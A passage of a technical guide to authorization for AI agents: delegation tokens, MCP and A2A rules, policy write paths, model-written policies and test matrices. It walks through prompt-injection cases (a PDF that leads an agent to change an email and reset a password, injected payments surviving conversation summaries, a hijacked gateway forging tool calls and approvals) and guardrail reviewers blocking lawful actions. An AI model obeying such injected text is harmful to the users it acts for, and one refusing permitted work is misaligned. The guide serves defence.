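3. The login service verifies both tokens and checks whether the booking assistant may act for the manager in this way. It then issues a new token for the finance agent.
4. The finance agent repeats the exchange to get a token for the records service.

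The last token contains claims like these:

```
{ "sub": "manager-17",
  "aud": "records-service",
  "scope": "refund:harbour",
  "exp": 1791378000,
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "booking-assistant" } } }
```

The token's `sub` claim names the user, the outer `act` claim names the agent currently acting for the user, and the inner `act` claim names the previous agent. RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so the receiving service cannot tell whether a request comes from the user or an agent.

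Under RFC 8693, the recipient bases access decisions on the token's top-level claims and its current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. The login service decides how much the new token permits, so the operator has to configure it to calculate the intersection at each exchange and put the result in `scope`. If the service copies the manager's full permissions instead, the token will allow too much even if it records the chain of actors perfectly.

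### Tokens for a single recipient

The `aud` claim limits where a token works. If every service accepted any token signed by the login service, a compromised finance agent could use a token it received to access the mail service. With audience restriction, the mail service rejects that token because its `aud` claim names the finance agent.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP client to name the intended server in a `resource` parameter in both its authorization request and its token request. The client must send the parameter even if the login service doesn't support it, in which case the service could ignore it and issue a token that isn't restricted to the intended server. The protection therefore depends on the receiving server, which must reject tokens not issued for it.

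A thief can still use a stolen audience-restricted token at the service it is meant for. Short expiry times reduce that risk. Tying the token to a cryptographic key gives stronger protection, because the sender must also prove it holds the key.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Token exchange needs a call to the login service at every hop. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let a holder restrict a token without contacting anyone. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each holder can add a condition, called a caveat:

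s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

HMAC computes a message authentication code. The holder passes on the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest value of s. Anyone with that value can add another caveat. Removing a caveat would require the previous value of s, which can't feasibly be computed from the latest one.

For the refund, the records service could issue a macaroon for the manager's session with the caveat `hotel = harbour`. The booking assistant adds `action = refund` and `booking = 4471`, and the finance agent adds `amount <= 180`. The records service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the value it received, and checks every caveat against the proposed call. It must refuse the call if it cannot interpret a caveat.

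This builds the "may only narrow" rule into the token, so even an untrusted agent can safely add a caveat. But an agent that adds none passes on all the authority it holds, and the booking assistant still has the broader token it received. Verifying a macaroon requires K, which can also be used to issue new ones, so macaroons work best when the same service issues and checks them. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this problem by using public-key signatures.

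### What each receiver checks

With token exchange, the three receivers should expect different values:

| Receiver | Audience | Subject | Current actor | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistant | Booking assistant | Manager | None | The Harbour |
| Finance agent | Finance agent | Manager | Booking assistant | Refunds at the Harbour |
| Records service | Records service | Manager | Finance agent | Refunds at the Harbour |

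The finance agent and the records service can use the same code:

```
receive(request):
    t = verify(request.token, LOGIN_SERVICE_KEYS)
    refuse unless t.aud == MY_NAME and now < t.exp
    refuse unless t.act exists and t.act.sub == authenticated_peer(request)
    refuse unless request.action is in t.scope
    authorize(t.sub, request)       # the checks on the actual arguments
```

The third check compares the actor in the token with the program at the other end of the connection, which might prove its identity with a certificate. If another program steals the finance agent's token, the names won't match. The code never reads `on_behalf_of`. The last line runs the per-call checks, which the token does not replace.

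### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, makes authorization optional. Its detailed authorization rules apply to servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. To call that service, the server must use a separate token issued by the service's own authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits and can make the receiving service's logs show the wrong source. An attacker with a stolen token could also use the server as a proxy to extract data.

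A server can obey this rule and still lose the user's identity. A token for the server's own service account is separate and correctly issued, but it contains nothing about the manager. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, noted that the specification left delegation to the implementer and that developers had an open request for explicit token exchange support. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), by a security vendor, similarly criticized the July version's release candidate for still leaving agent identity, delegation and audit outside the specification. An operator should therefore check which user the second token identifies, as well as whether it is a different token.

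**Consent given to a proxy.** Some MCP servers act as a proxy for another company's service and use one fixed client ID there for all their clients. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The manager approves the proxy at an outside accounting service, which stores a cookie in her browser recording her consent.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving a return address the attacker controls, and sends the manager a link.
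3. She clicks the link. The accounting service recognises the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then act as the manager.

The cookie records that she approved the proxy, but here it counts as approval of a client she has never seen. MCP requires the proxy to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved and to ask for her approval before contacting the accounting service. The proxy must also check that the return address exactly matches the registered one. It must not set the cookie that tracks the login attempt until she approves, because an attacker could otherwise skip the proxy's consent screen.

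MCP has deprecated the open registration that this attack uses but still supports it for compatibility. The replacement identifies a client by the web address where its description is published. An attacker can publish a description too, so it is still wise for a proxy to ask for consent.

**Session identifiers.** Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. A server that must keep state between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the July release (2026) recommends letting the model see the handle and pass it between tools.

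A caller or an injected instruction can therefore change the handle. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should store the handle's state under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token. A receptionist who guesses the manager's handle then can't access the manager's state. But the manager's own handles for the Harbour and the Airport would both pass this check, so the hotel group would also have to check the handle's hotel against the session's scope, or leave the hotel out of the handle.

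MCP clients and servers can attach their names and versions to messages. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these values and that programs should not use them for security decisions. OpenClaw made this mistake by identifying its bridge from a label the client had declared.

Tool annotations need similar caution. A server can attach `readOnlyHint` to a tool to indicate that it changes nothing, or `destructiveHint` to indicate that it may destroy data. The November revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) repeats this. By default, a tool without annotations counts as able to change and destroy data. This default doesn't help when a developer marks a deletion tool as read-only, so an operator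 should base approval rules on their own review of each tool.

**Headers copied from the message.** The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to repeat the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, so that a gateway can apply rules without reading the message body. A gateway might then approve a request whose header names `read_booking` but whose body calls `issue_refund`. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* requires servers that read the body to reject requests whose headers don't match it. Older protocol versions have no such rule, so gateways that enforce policy from the headers should refuse requests that declare an older version or none. A server can also have clients copy tool arguments into headers. If the hotel is one of those arguments, a match proves only that the header and body agree, since the model may have supplied the value in both.

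### Where the Agent2Agent protocol puts identity

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that A2A keeps user and client identity out of the message. The client sends its credentials through the HTTP connection, as an ordinary web application would, and the receiving server decides what they permit. *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of version 1.0 on ai-era.pages.dev, quotes a requirement that the server use those credentials to authenticate every request. A server that follows this rule does not need to read an `on_behalf_of` field in the message.

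A service may authenticate the calling agent without identifying the user behind it. agentic-portal.pages.dev's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* defines a client as an application or agent that makes requests on behalf of a user or another system. If the booking assistant authenticates with its own API key, the finance agent can verify that the assistant is calling but has no reliable information about the manager. A2A permits several kinds of credential, and in this case the operator should choose a token that identifies both the assistant and the manager.

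Some A2A metadata can also look more trustworthy than it is. Google Cloud documents a `tenant` field that an agent publishes and its clients use in their requests. A client could send another tenant's value, so the server should use the field for routing and check it against the verified identity.

An agent publishes its address, skills and login requirements in a document called an agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. A signature on the card lets the client detect changes if the client verifies it against a signer it already trusts. The signature does not show that the agent is safe or approved for every tenant.

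An A2A agent can also pause mid-task to request more authority. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the request can pass back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide, but version 1.0 of the protocol deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The finance agent could therefore store the manager's approval of one refund as permission for refunds in general without either agent breaking the protocol. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system for managing such permissions, but the gap exists regardless of which product is used to fill it.

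### Drafts still in progress

RFC 8693 dates from 2020, before anyone built agents like these, and work on rules written for agents was still under way in 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, circulates proposals as Internet-Drafts that their authors can change or abandon. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) describes a draft on sharing authorization information between domains that sets out the threats to agents working across organizations. SC Media also describes a framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published on April 17. The framework uses tokens that preserve the chain of delegation, but it is guidance, not an IETF standard.

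Another IETF draft defines the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, which lets a company's login service confirm an employee's identity to another service's login service. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, reports that on June 18 MCP released an extension based on the grant that lets a company approve servers centrally. The extension helps with the manager's access to an MCP server. It does not determine whose authority that server uses for its own calls, so the operator still has to design that part.

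### Did the user want this action?

All of these checks can succeed on a request the manager never made. In SC Media, Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to the IETF's work on agent identity, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a PDF. Hidden instructions in the file make the agent change a customer's email address and reset the password. The credentials are short-lived, and the delegation chain is still valid because it records who delegated authority but not what they wanted done with it.

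Siu and colleagues make the same distinction between source authorization (where an instruction came from) and action alignment (whether the action serves the user's task). They express action alignment through oracle functions, which specify the information a perfect check would need without assuming that anyone can build one.

Kale proposes a signed intent digest. When the manager submits a request, ordinary software outside the model hashes it and signs the hash together with a declared operation and the session ID. Every tool call carries the digest, and each tool checks that it is present, that the signature is valid and that the declared operation matches the one about to run. In the PDF example, the declared operation would be a summary, so the tool that changes email addresses would reject the call. An agent in the middle of the chain couldn't alter the digest without invalidating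 the signature.

How much this helps depends on how precisely the operation is declared. The manager's refund might be declared only as `issue_refund`, in which case the digest would remain valid even if a guest's email substituted another bank account. The tool can use the hash of the manager's sentence to check that the text is unchanged, but not that the account fits it. Kale's four fields include no expiry time or limit on use, so the same digest could accompany several refunds in one session.

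A person or program must also translate an instruction like "refund the deposit on the cancelled booking" into an operation. A model can do this before reading any email, as CaMeL's planner does, but it can still misinterpret the instruction. For an instruction as broad as "deal with my inbox", no short list of operations would be both useful and restrictive.

Kale also recommends splitting serious actions into a draft and a separate commit. The commit tool checks that the draft is recent and examines the state of the session. Human approval is optional. Kale expects the commit step to catch an injected action. But if the same agent can call both tools, an injected instruction can create a draft and commit it moments later, so stopping the attack depends on the human approval.

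A more precise digest would cover the booking, the amount and the destination account after the manager has confirmed them on a screen the agent can't operate. This extends the single-use approval in Jing's design across several agents:

```
confirmed = { user: "manager-17", action: "issue_refund",
              booking: 4471, amount: 180, account: "...",
              recipient: "records-service", expires: ..., use_once: id }
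signature = sign(confirmed)
```

The records service verifies the signature, compares every value with the call and marks the identifier as used, so neither agent can change the account or repeat the refund. If the login service or the runtime holds the signing key, the signature proves only that this software recorded a confirmation. A signature from a key on the manager's device would be better evidence that she gave the confirmation, provided the agent cannot use the device.

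This works only if the manager confirms each refund. Confirming every action is reasonable for payments but would defeat the purpose of delegating routine mail.

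## Controlling who can change the policy

A check on each tool call is only as reliable as the rules it applies. If a receptionist who may refund at most 200 euros can raise her own limit, she can issue a larger refund without deceiving the model.

The inventory of inputs already lists who can write each field. For rules, the reviewer also has to list every code path that saves a new value, because one path may lack a check that the others have. The hotel group's assistant would have at least six:

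| Write path | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Administration interface | The settings page saves a refund limit | The user may change this field, not just this record |
| Chat command | A command adds someone to the list of people who may message the assistant | The same permission that the settings page requires |
| Session state | The session moves from the Harbour to the Airport | The manager chose the hotel on a screen the agent can't operate, and she is entitled to it |
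| Per-request override | A client asks for read-only access | The override can only narrow, and only for this request |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves "large refunds need no approval" | Authorization code never reads rules from a store the agent can write |
| Keys that users issue to themselves | The manager creates a key for a reporting script | The key permits nothing that she may not do herself |

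Changing a policy rule should require at least as much authority as setting it. If only the regional director may set refund limits, nobody else should be able to change one through a chat command or a script. The code that saves the value should enforce this, because an earlier check, such as one at the web server, protects only the requests that pass through it.

### Two OpenClaw chat commands

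In OpenClaw, a client needs the scope `operator.write` to send a chat message and `operator.admin` to change the configuration. A client with only the write scope got an error if it tried to edit the configuration directly through `config.patch`. But it could send the command `/allowlist` as a chat message and change the same settings. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* (2026) traces how this happened:

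1. `chat.send` accepted the message and marked its sender as authorized to use commands. It also attached the client's scopes.
2. The `/allowlist` handler checked the general mark but not the scopes.
3. The handler edited the list of people who may message the agent and saved the configuration file.

The `/allowlist` handler had the information it needed to reject the change but never read it. OpenClaw's developers had already added an administrator check to the `/config` and `/plugins` commands but missed `/allowlist`. The fix runs the same check before the handler edits anything. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.24* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-35621, rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10.

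The `/send` command had a similar flaw. It turns the agent's replies on or off for a session, and OpenClaw's documentation reserves it for the owner. According to OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* (2026), the handler checked only whether the sender could use commands in general. OpenClaw separately determined whether the sender was the owner, but the handler did not use the result. A non-owner with command access could therefore silence the agent in that chat, or turn replies back on after the owner had stopped them. An earlier advisory had covered the same mistake in `/config` and `/debug`. Release 2026.3.24 fixed `/allowlist` and `/send`.

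The `/send` flaw also shows that callers should not always be free to narrow permissions. Turning replies off only removes something the agent could do, yet it harms everyone else in the chat. A caller may narrow their own request without special authority, but changing a saved setting that affects other people needs a permission check, whether the change narrows or widens permissions.

Copying the check into each command leaves the next command's developer free to forget it. A safer design gives the runtime one function that can save policy:

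```
change_policy(actor, setting, new_value):      # actor comes from the verified credential
    rule = WRITE_RULES[setting]                # an unlisted setting ends the request
    refuse unless rule.permission in actor.permissions
    refuse unless rule.accepts(new_value)
    save_new_version(setting, new_value, actor.id)
```

If only this function's database account can write to the policy table, a command handler that tries to bypass it gets a permission error.

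### Keys and roles in LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model providers. Its users authenticate with keys that they can create themselves, and each user's role determines which routes (addresses on the server) they may call. A key can also have an `allowed_routes` list, which is supposed to restrict it further.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains why the list did the opposite. Let R be the routes that the user's role permits and K the routes listed on the key. LiteLLM first checked whether the route was in R, and if it wasn't, accepted it if it was in K. It then checked that the route was in K. For a key with a non-empty list, the result was

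(R ∪ K) ∩ K = K,

so the role no longer mattered. When a user created a key, LiteLLM checked that the key belonged to that user but saved the list unexamined. An ordinary user could list administrator routes and then call them. OSV's *LiteLLM < 1.83.14 Privilege Escalation via API Key Generation* (2026) records this as CVE-2026-47101.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-47102, was a mass assignment vulnerability. LiteLLM checked that users were updating their own account record but not which fields they changed, so a user could change their own `user_role`. OSV's *LiteLLM < 1.83.10 Privilege Escalation via User Update* (2026) notes that an organization's administrator had legitimate access to this function and could use it to become administrator of the whole gateway. An ordinary user had to exploit the key flaw first. Both flaws have a severity of 8.7.

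The repairs took several attempts because the gap in the code that created keys for users also existed in the code that updated keys, regenerated them and created them for service accounts. On April 9, 2026, the developers stopped ordinary users from setting `allowed_routes`, and on April 24 they closed the remaining bypasses. Version 1.83.14 was the first with all the fixes.

An operator can make such omissions less dangerous by computing R ∩ K each time someone uses a key. An overly broad list then grants nothing extra, even if one of the functions that saves it has no check. If R is the role's current permissions, demoting a user also immediately reduces what their old keys can do. If administrators need keys that exceed a role, they should record those grants in a separate field that ordinary users can't write.

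A LiteLLM administrator can make the server run code, so the flaws led to control of the gateway. Obsidian Security then demonstrated an attack on a developer who used the coding agent Claude Code through the gateway. The attacker replaced the model's reply with a tool call, which the agent ran on the developer's machine. A model was supposed to approve each call, but that check went through the same gateway, so the attacker altered it too. An operator who uses a model to approve calls should therefore reach it by a route that the gateway's administrators can't change.

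### Why let a model write policy?

Some developers deliberately let a language model change the policy. They want to support open-ended tasks, for which allowlists don't work because a fixed policy broad enough for every request permits too much.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted, but not the emails or files the agent will read later. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. For "respond to any urgent work emails", the policy might allow messages only from the user to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid deletion.

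Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, allowing no changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca's security result comes from one planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but one email is a very small test, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

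Conseca can't write precise rules for a request like "do what my manager's email asks", because the policy model isn't allowed to read the email. Its protection also depends on which information the developer chooses to trust. For example, the prototype trusted file names. If the assistant saves attachments under the names their senders chose, an outsider can insert text into the policy model's input.

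*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also lets a model revise the policy after the agent has read outside data. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Prohibitions take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. After each tool call, a model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.

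An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds for every possible value, then compares the two versions. With A(P) as the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that a colleague emailed her. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires a Slack message, so the model proposes adding the Slack tool, and Progent asks for approval. Once the assistant has looked up the right recipient, the model can restrict the tool to that person without approval. If another email then leads the model to propose a change that would allow sending the inbox to a stranger, the solver detects that the change expands the policy.

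Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling expansions on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Approve every expansion | 1.0% |
| Deny every expansion | Slightly lower than 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would not have to answer many requests. The 1.0% figure shows that the policy model usually wrote sensible rules despite these attacks. It doesn't demonstrate Progent's formal guarantee, because a solver can't restrain a system that approves every request. The 0% figure depends on a careful reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments or adds a malicious recipient.

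### The case against

Mellafe Zuvic, whose ScopeGate takes no policy from any model, argues that letting a model write the scope is circular. Injected text that changes the account in a payment call could also change the list of accounts the runtime checks it against.

This argument is convincing when the policy model reads the attacker's text. It doesn't apply directly to Conseca, whose policy model reads only trusted information. But Mellafe Zuvic also considers models that someone has poisoned during training to take a chosen action when given a trigger phrase. If such a model wrote policy, keeping emails away from it would not be enough.

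A model can also write a bad policy without any attacker. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written requirements into Rego, a policy language, in one step. The model's deny rules were wrong in 62.5% of the policies that should have denied something, even though such code can pass automated syntax checks. One common fault was to set a default of "not allowed" without an active rule to prohibit the action. The model also left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership. These figures are for the simple baseline that the paper compares with its own method, not for Conseca or Progent. They do show why someone has to test what a policy does as well as whether it runs.

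*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that formal policy languages can't define "sensitive" in a rule such as "do not share sensitive data". Existing systems usually have a model translate such rules, and nobody validates its output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that people also make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand. It also warns that Progent's updates could relax the rules when a tool result contains an attack. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but an operator who approves every relaxation is still exposed.

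### When a summary becomes the user's request

Conseca and Progent assume that the policy model receives the user's own words. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that long conversations can break this assumption. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the agent program has a model summarize the earlier part. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, and the program inserted every one as a user message.

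Progent normally writes one policy per session. Fei and colleagues changed it to write a new policy for each user request, because the agent completed 12% of later tasks with a fixed policy and 68% when the policy followed the user's requests. But the modified Progent treated a summary written by the model as the user's request. In one example, a bank transaction contained an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent refused the payment. The summary then listed the payment as unfinished work, so the next policy allowed only one transfer, which was the payment to the attacker.

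The attack also worked when the attacker's text contained no instruction. In another test, a user who had already named a payee asked the agent to pay the rent, and a notice gave a different account as ordinary data. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

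A better summary can't fully solve this. Suppose the conversation contains an invoice. Let p_L be the probability that the resulting policy allows payment to the invoice's account when the real supplier wrote it, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases and TV is the total variation distance between them. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If a forged laundry invoice looks exactly like a real one and the rest of the text is the same, the distance is 0, and the policy allows the forged account as often as the real one.

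Their repair gives the agent the summary but gives the policy model only the user's original messages. The runtime attaches an authentication code to each message when it arrives and later verifies that the list is complete and in order. Without the completeness check, an attacker could remove the manager's "cancel that" and leave "pay the laundry" in force. If any check fails, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs with this repair, no attacker action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary.

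Files that the agent can edit pose the same danger. Some coding agents load a project's instruction file as a user message at the start of each session, so text that the agent wrote in an earlier session can influence the current policy.

### Letting models propose narrower rules

The operator can instead write an outer limit by hand and let a model restrict it for each task. If both policies must allow a call,

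A(effective) = A(operator) ∩ A(model).

A mistaken or manipulated model can then block legitimate work but can't permit anything the operator has ruled out. This design breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule as written, since part of the policy comes from a model. But it prevents the harm he describes, because the model can't add an account to the operator's list.

Progent has a similar feature, but it works differently. An operator can write a generic policy that applies to every task, and Shi and colleagues state that combining it with the model's policy never allows more than the generic policy alone. In their published algorithm, however, a call that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids goes on to the model's policy, which can allow it. Listing the permitted tools would therefore not set a limit unless the operator also explicitly forbade everything else or changed the code to require both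 policies to allow a call.

The comparison also has to test whether the old policy's set of permitted calls contains the new policy's set, rather than which set is larger. If a model replaces one permitted recipient with another, the number of recipients stays the same, but the policy now allows a call it previously refused. Progent's formal definition counts this as an expansion, although its introductory description mentions only strictly larger sets.

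Even if the model can only narrow the policy, an attacker can still choose among the permitted values. If the operator allows payments to any supplier, an injected email can get the model to narrow the policy to the attacker's account. The solver would approve the narrower policy, which would then block payments to the real supplier. The operator's own rule therefore still has to limit which accounts can receive payments.

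*ActGov* (2026) uses a model to draft policies before deployment from tool descriptions and records of normal tasks and past attacks. A solver then searches for calls that the draft would allow in violation of requirements set beforehand, and the developer deploys the policy only if the solver finds none. This catches contradictions and omissions that the requirements cover, but the requirements can also be incomplete. A solver can also produce an example of a call that a draft newly permits, such as "a receptionist could refund 5,000 euros", which a reviewer may find easier to judge than the rule itself.

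### Freezing a policy without delaying revocation

Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay the same for a whole conversation, so that nobody can change it between the check and the action. But if the hotel group dismisses a manager at noon, her access should end then, even if her conversation is still going.

The operator can freeze permissions without freezing revocations. If P₀ is the operator's policy at the start of the session and Pₜ the policy now, the runtime can require

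A(t) = A(P₀) ∩ A(Pₜ).

Revocations then take effect on the next call, while new permissions take effect only in the next session. This also prevents the LangChain problem described earlier, in which raising an approval threshold let a rejected refund go through, because the lower threshold from the start of the session would still apply.

Stored permissions and unexpired tokens can keep working after access is revoked, and exchanging tokens can keep access open even longer. Suppose a service accepts 15-minute tokens without checking whether they have been revoked. If an agent exchanges a token after 14 minutes for a new 15-minute one, access can last 29 minutes in total. *AgentCap* prevents this because a token passed to another agent can't expire later than the original. For payments and other serious actions, the runtime should look up the current policy on every call and deny the call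 if the lookup fails.

Saving each policy change as a new version, with its author and time, lets the operator determine which rules applied to a past decision. Old versions also become easy to restore, but restoring one can bring back permissions that have since been revoked. It should therefore require the same authority as granting those permissions.

An emergency stop can have different rules for who can trigger it and who can lift it. The hotel group might let any duty manager suspend the assistant's refunds, because an unnecessary suspension creates a few hours of manual work, but let only the regional director resume them.

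## Testing the separation

The isolation property from the first section can serve directly as a test. The tester keeps the verified credential and the proposed action fixed, varies everything the caller can send, and checks that no variation makes the decision more permissive. Decisions rank in the order deny, ask a person, allow. If D(v, u, a) is the decision on action a and ∅ stands for a request with no caller metadata, the requirement is

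D(v, u, a) ≤ D(v, ∅, a) for every u.

The test has to compare each request with the one that has no metadata. Comparing any two requests would raise false alarms, because a client that stops sending `read_only=true` legitimately regains its permissions.

This test can use a stub, a small program that takes the language model's place. The stub can propose the same call every time, so any difference in the result comes from the runtime. Without a model to wait for, the tester can also run thousands of cases.

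Checking only the inequality would have missed OpenClaw's voice-channel flaw. The channel treated a missing ownership field as true, so a request with no metadata already received too much access. The tester therefore also needs an expected result for each call, taken from the operator's rules rather than the runtime's output.

### A matrix for the hotel assistant

Suppose the manager is working at the Harbour and may refund up to 500 euros at a time. The stub proposes three refunds:

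- 180 euros for a cancelled Harbour booking, which the rules permit;
- 180 euros for a cancelled Airport booking, which is outside her session's scope;
- 800 euros for a cancelled Harbour booking, which is over her limit.

Each forbidden refund breaks only one rule. If the Airport booking had not been cancelled, the runtime would refuse the refund for that reason, and the test would pass even if the caller had moved the session to the Airport.

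In this example, the browser sends `hotel` and `role` as ordinary metadata that authorization code never reads, while `refund_limit` is a reserved name.

| Case | What the tester changes | Permitted refund | Both forbidden refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Absent | No caller metadata | Allow | Deny |
| 2. False values | `hotel=airport` and `role=regional-director` | Allow | Deny |
| 3. Duplicated | `hotel` twice, with different values | Refuse the request | Refuse the request |
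| 4. Malformed | `read_only=maybe` | Refuse the request | Refuse the request |
| 5. Reserved | `refund_limit=18000` | Refuse the request and notify the operator | Refuse the request and notify the operator |
| 6. Forged header | A header naming the regional director, sent with the manager's valid token | Allow, and log the manager as the user | Deny |
| 7. Narrowing | `read_only=true` | Deny | Deny |
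| 8. Missing trusted value | No hotel in the session store | Deny | Deny |

Duplicates are dangerous because two programs may read different copies. A proxy could check the first `hotel` while the runtime uses the second. In case 4, a runtime that ignored the bad value would satisfy the inequality but give full permissions to a client that had tried to restrict its own session. Case 8 changes a trusted value instead of a caller-supplied one to check that the runtime fails closed.

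The test itself is short:

```
for each entry_point, case, call:
    reset(test_records)
    result = send(entry_point, MANAGER_TOKEN, case, stub_model(call))
    check result.decision == EXPECTED[case, call]
    check result.policy_context == REFERENCE_CONTEXT    # cases 1, 2 and 6
```

Without the reset, refunds from earlier cases would count toward the manager's daily limit and could cause a denial that looks like a pass. The last line tests the strict form of isolation. It catches a changed fact even if none of the three refunds depends on it.

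Some flaws appear only when two fields change together. With ten fields and six variations of each, there are 60 single changes and 1,620 pairs, which a stub can run quickly. Testing every combination would take about 282 million runs. OpenClaw's wildcard flaw occurred only when the operator's configuration met three conditions, so the tester should also repeat the matrix under each configuration that people use.

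The loop covers every entry point because a fix on one path may be missing on another. Baig and colleagues ran the same 27 combinations of interface, tool and requested tenant through a command line and through MCP, and the decisions matched each time. They also tried plausible names for a setting that would turn off the masking of personal data, and none had any effect. An operator could test `skip_auth=true` and similar names the same way.

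### Refusal tests and positive controls

The matrix starts from a valid token, so the tester also has to check what happens without one. Baig and colleagues sent their production server seven kinds of bad credential:

- no token;
- an identity stated only in a forwarded header;
- a malformed or expired token;
- a token whose contents they had widened without signing it again;
- an unsigned token that declares it needs no signature (`alg=none`);
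- a token with well-formed claims and a corrupted signature;
- a token into which they had inserted a grant for the whole portfolio.

The server returned 401, the HTTP code for failed authentication, for all seven requests. But a server with the wrong verification key would also return 401 for these requests, and for those of every legitimate user. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the server accepts a valid token, because they did not want to create a live credential just for the experiment.

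An operator can fill this gap by testing requests in pairs. The tester first sends a valid token and confirms that the server returns the Harbour's bookings, then changes one claim without re-signing and confirms that the server refuses. Since the requests differ only in that claim, the change must have caused the refusal. The tests should also include a valid token issued for another service and case 6 of the matrix. The header test above had no token, so it shows that a header can't log someone in, but not that a header can't replace the identity in a receptionist's valid token.

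Database tests need positive controls too. Baig and colleagues checked that a user with no entitlement got no rows and that an unrelated user got only their own rows. The second check rules out a server that always returns nothing. They also supplied a scope containing tenant 1 and two malformed entries, and got no rows. The test account had no data under tenant 1, so this result could not show whether a valid entry still takes effect alongside malformed ones.

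They also found a test in their own code that could not fail, because it recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned. A tester can find such tests by breaking a copy of the system, for instance by removing the hotel filter, and checking whether the suite reports a failure.

A check can block a forbidden action without judging whether it was permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 scenarios for language models that review an agent's actions. Each scenario keeps the operation fixed and changes the evidence of permission. Two versions are permitted and two are forbidden, so a reviewer that always blocks is wrong half the time.

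One small model prevented all 80 forbidden actions in the test set under each of two output formats. It allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions in the first format, but 71 in the second. In the first format, the model often produced answers that the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the action. This accounted for 58 of the 80 forbidden actions prevented, and the model denied only the other 22. The test should therefore record why each action was blocked.

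Totals can also hide damage from a change. A second reviewer added to a stronger model prevented its single incorrect approval, but rejected 171 lawful requests that the first reviewer had approved. Jing and colleagues recommend three acceptance checks for any change to a guardrail: it blocks the designated forbidden actions, it returns usable decisions, and it still allows a list of lawful requests fixed in advance. A change fails if it no longer allows a request on that list, even if results improve elsewhere. For the hotel group, the list might include a refund to the original card and a reply to a guest.

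### Checking that every tool goes through the gate

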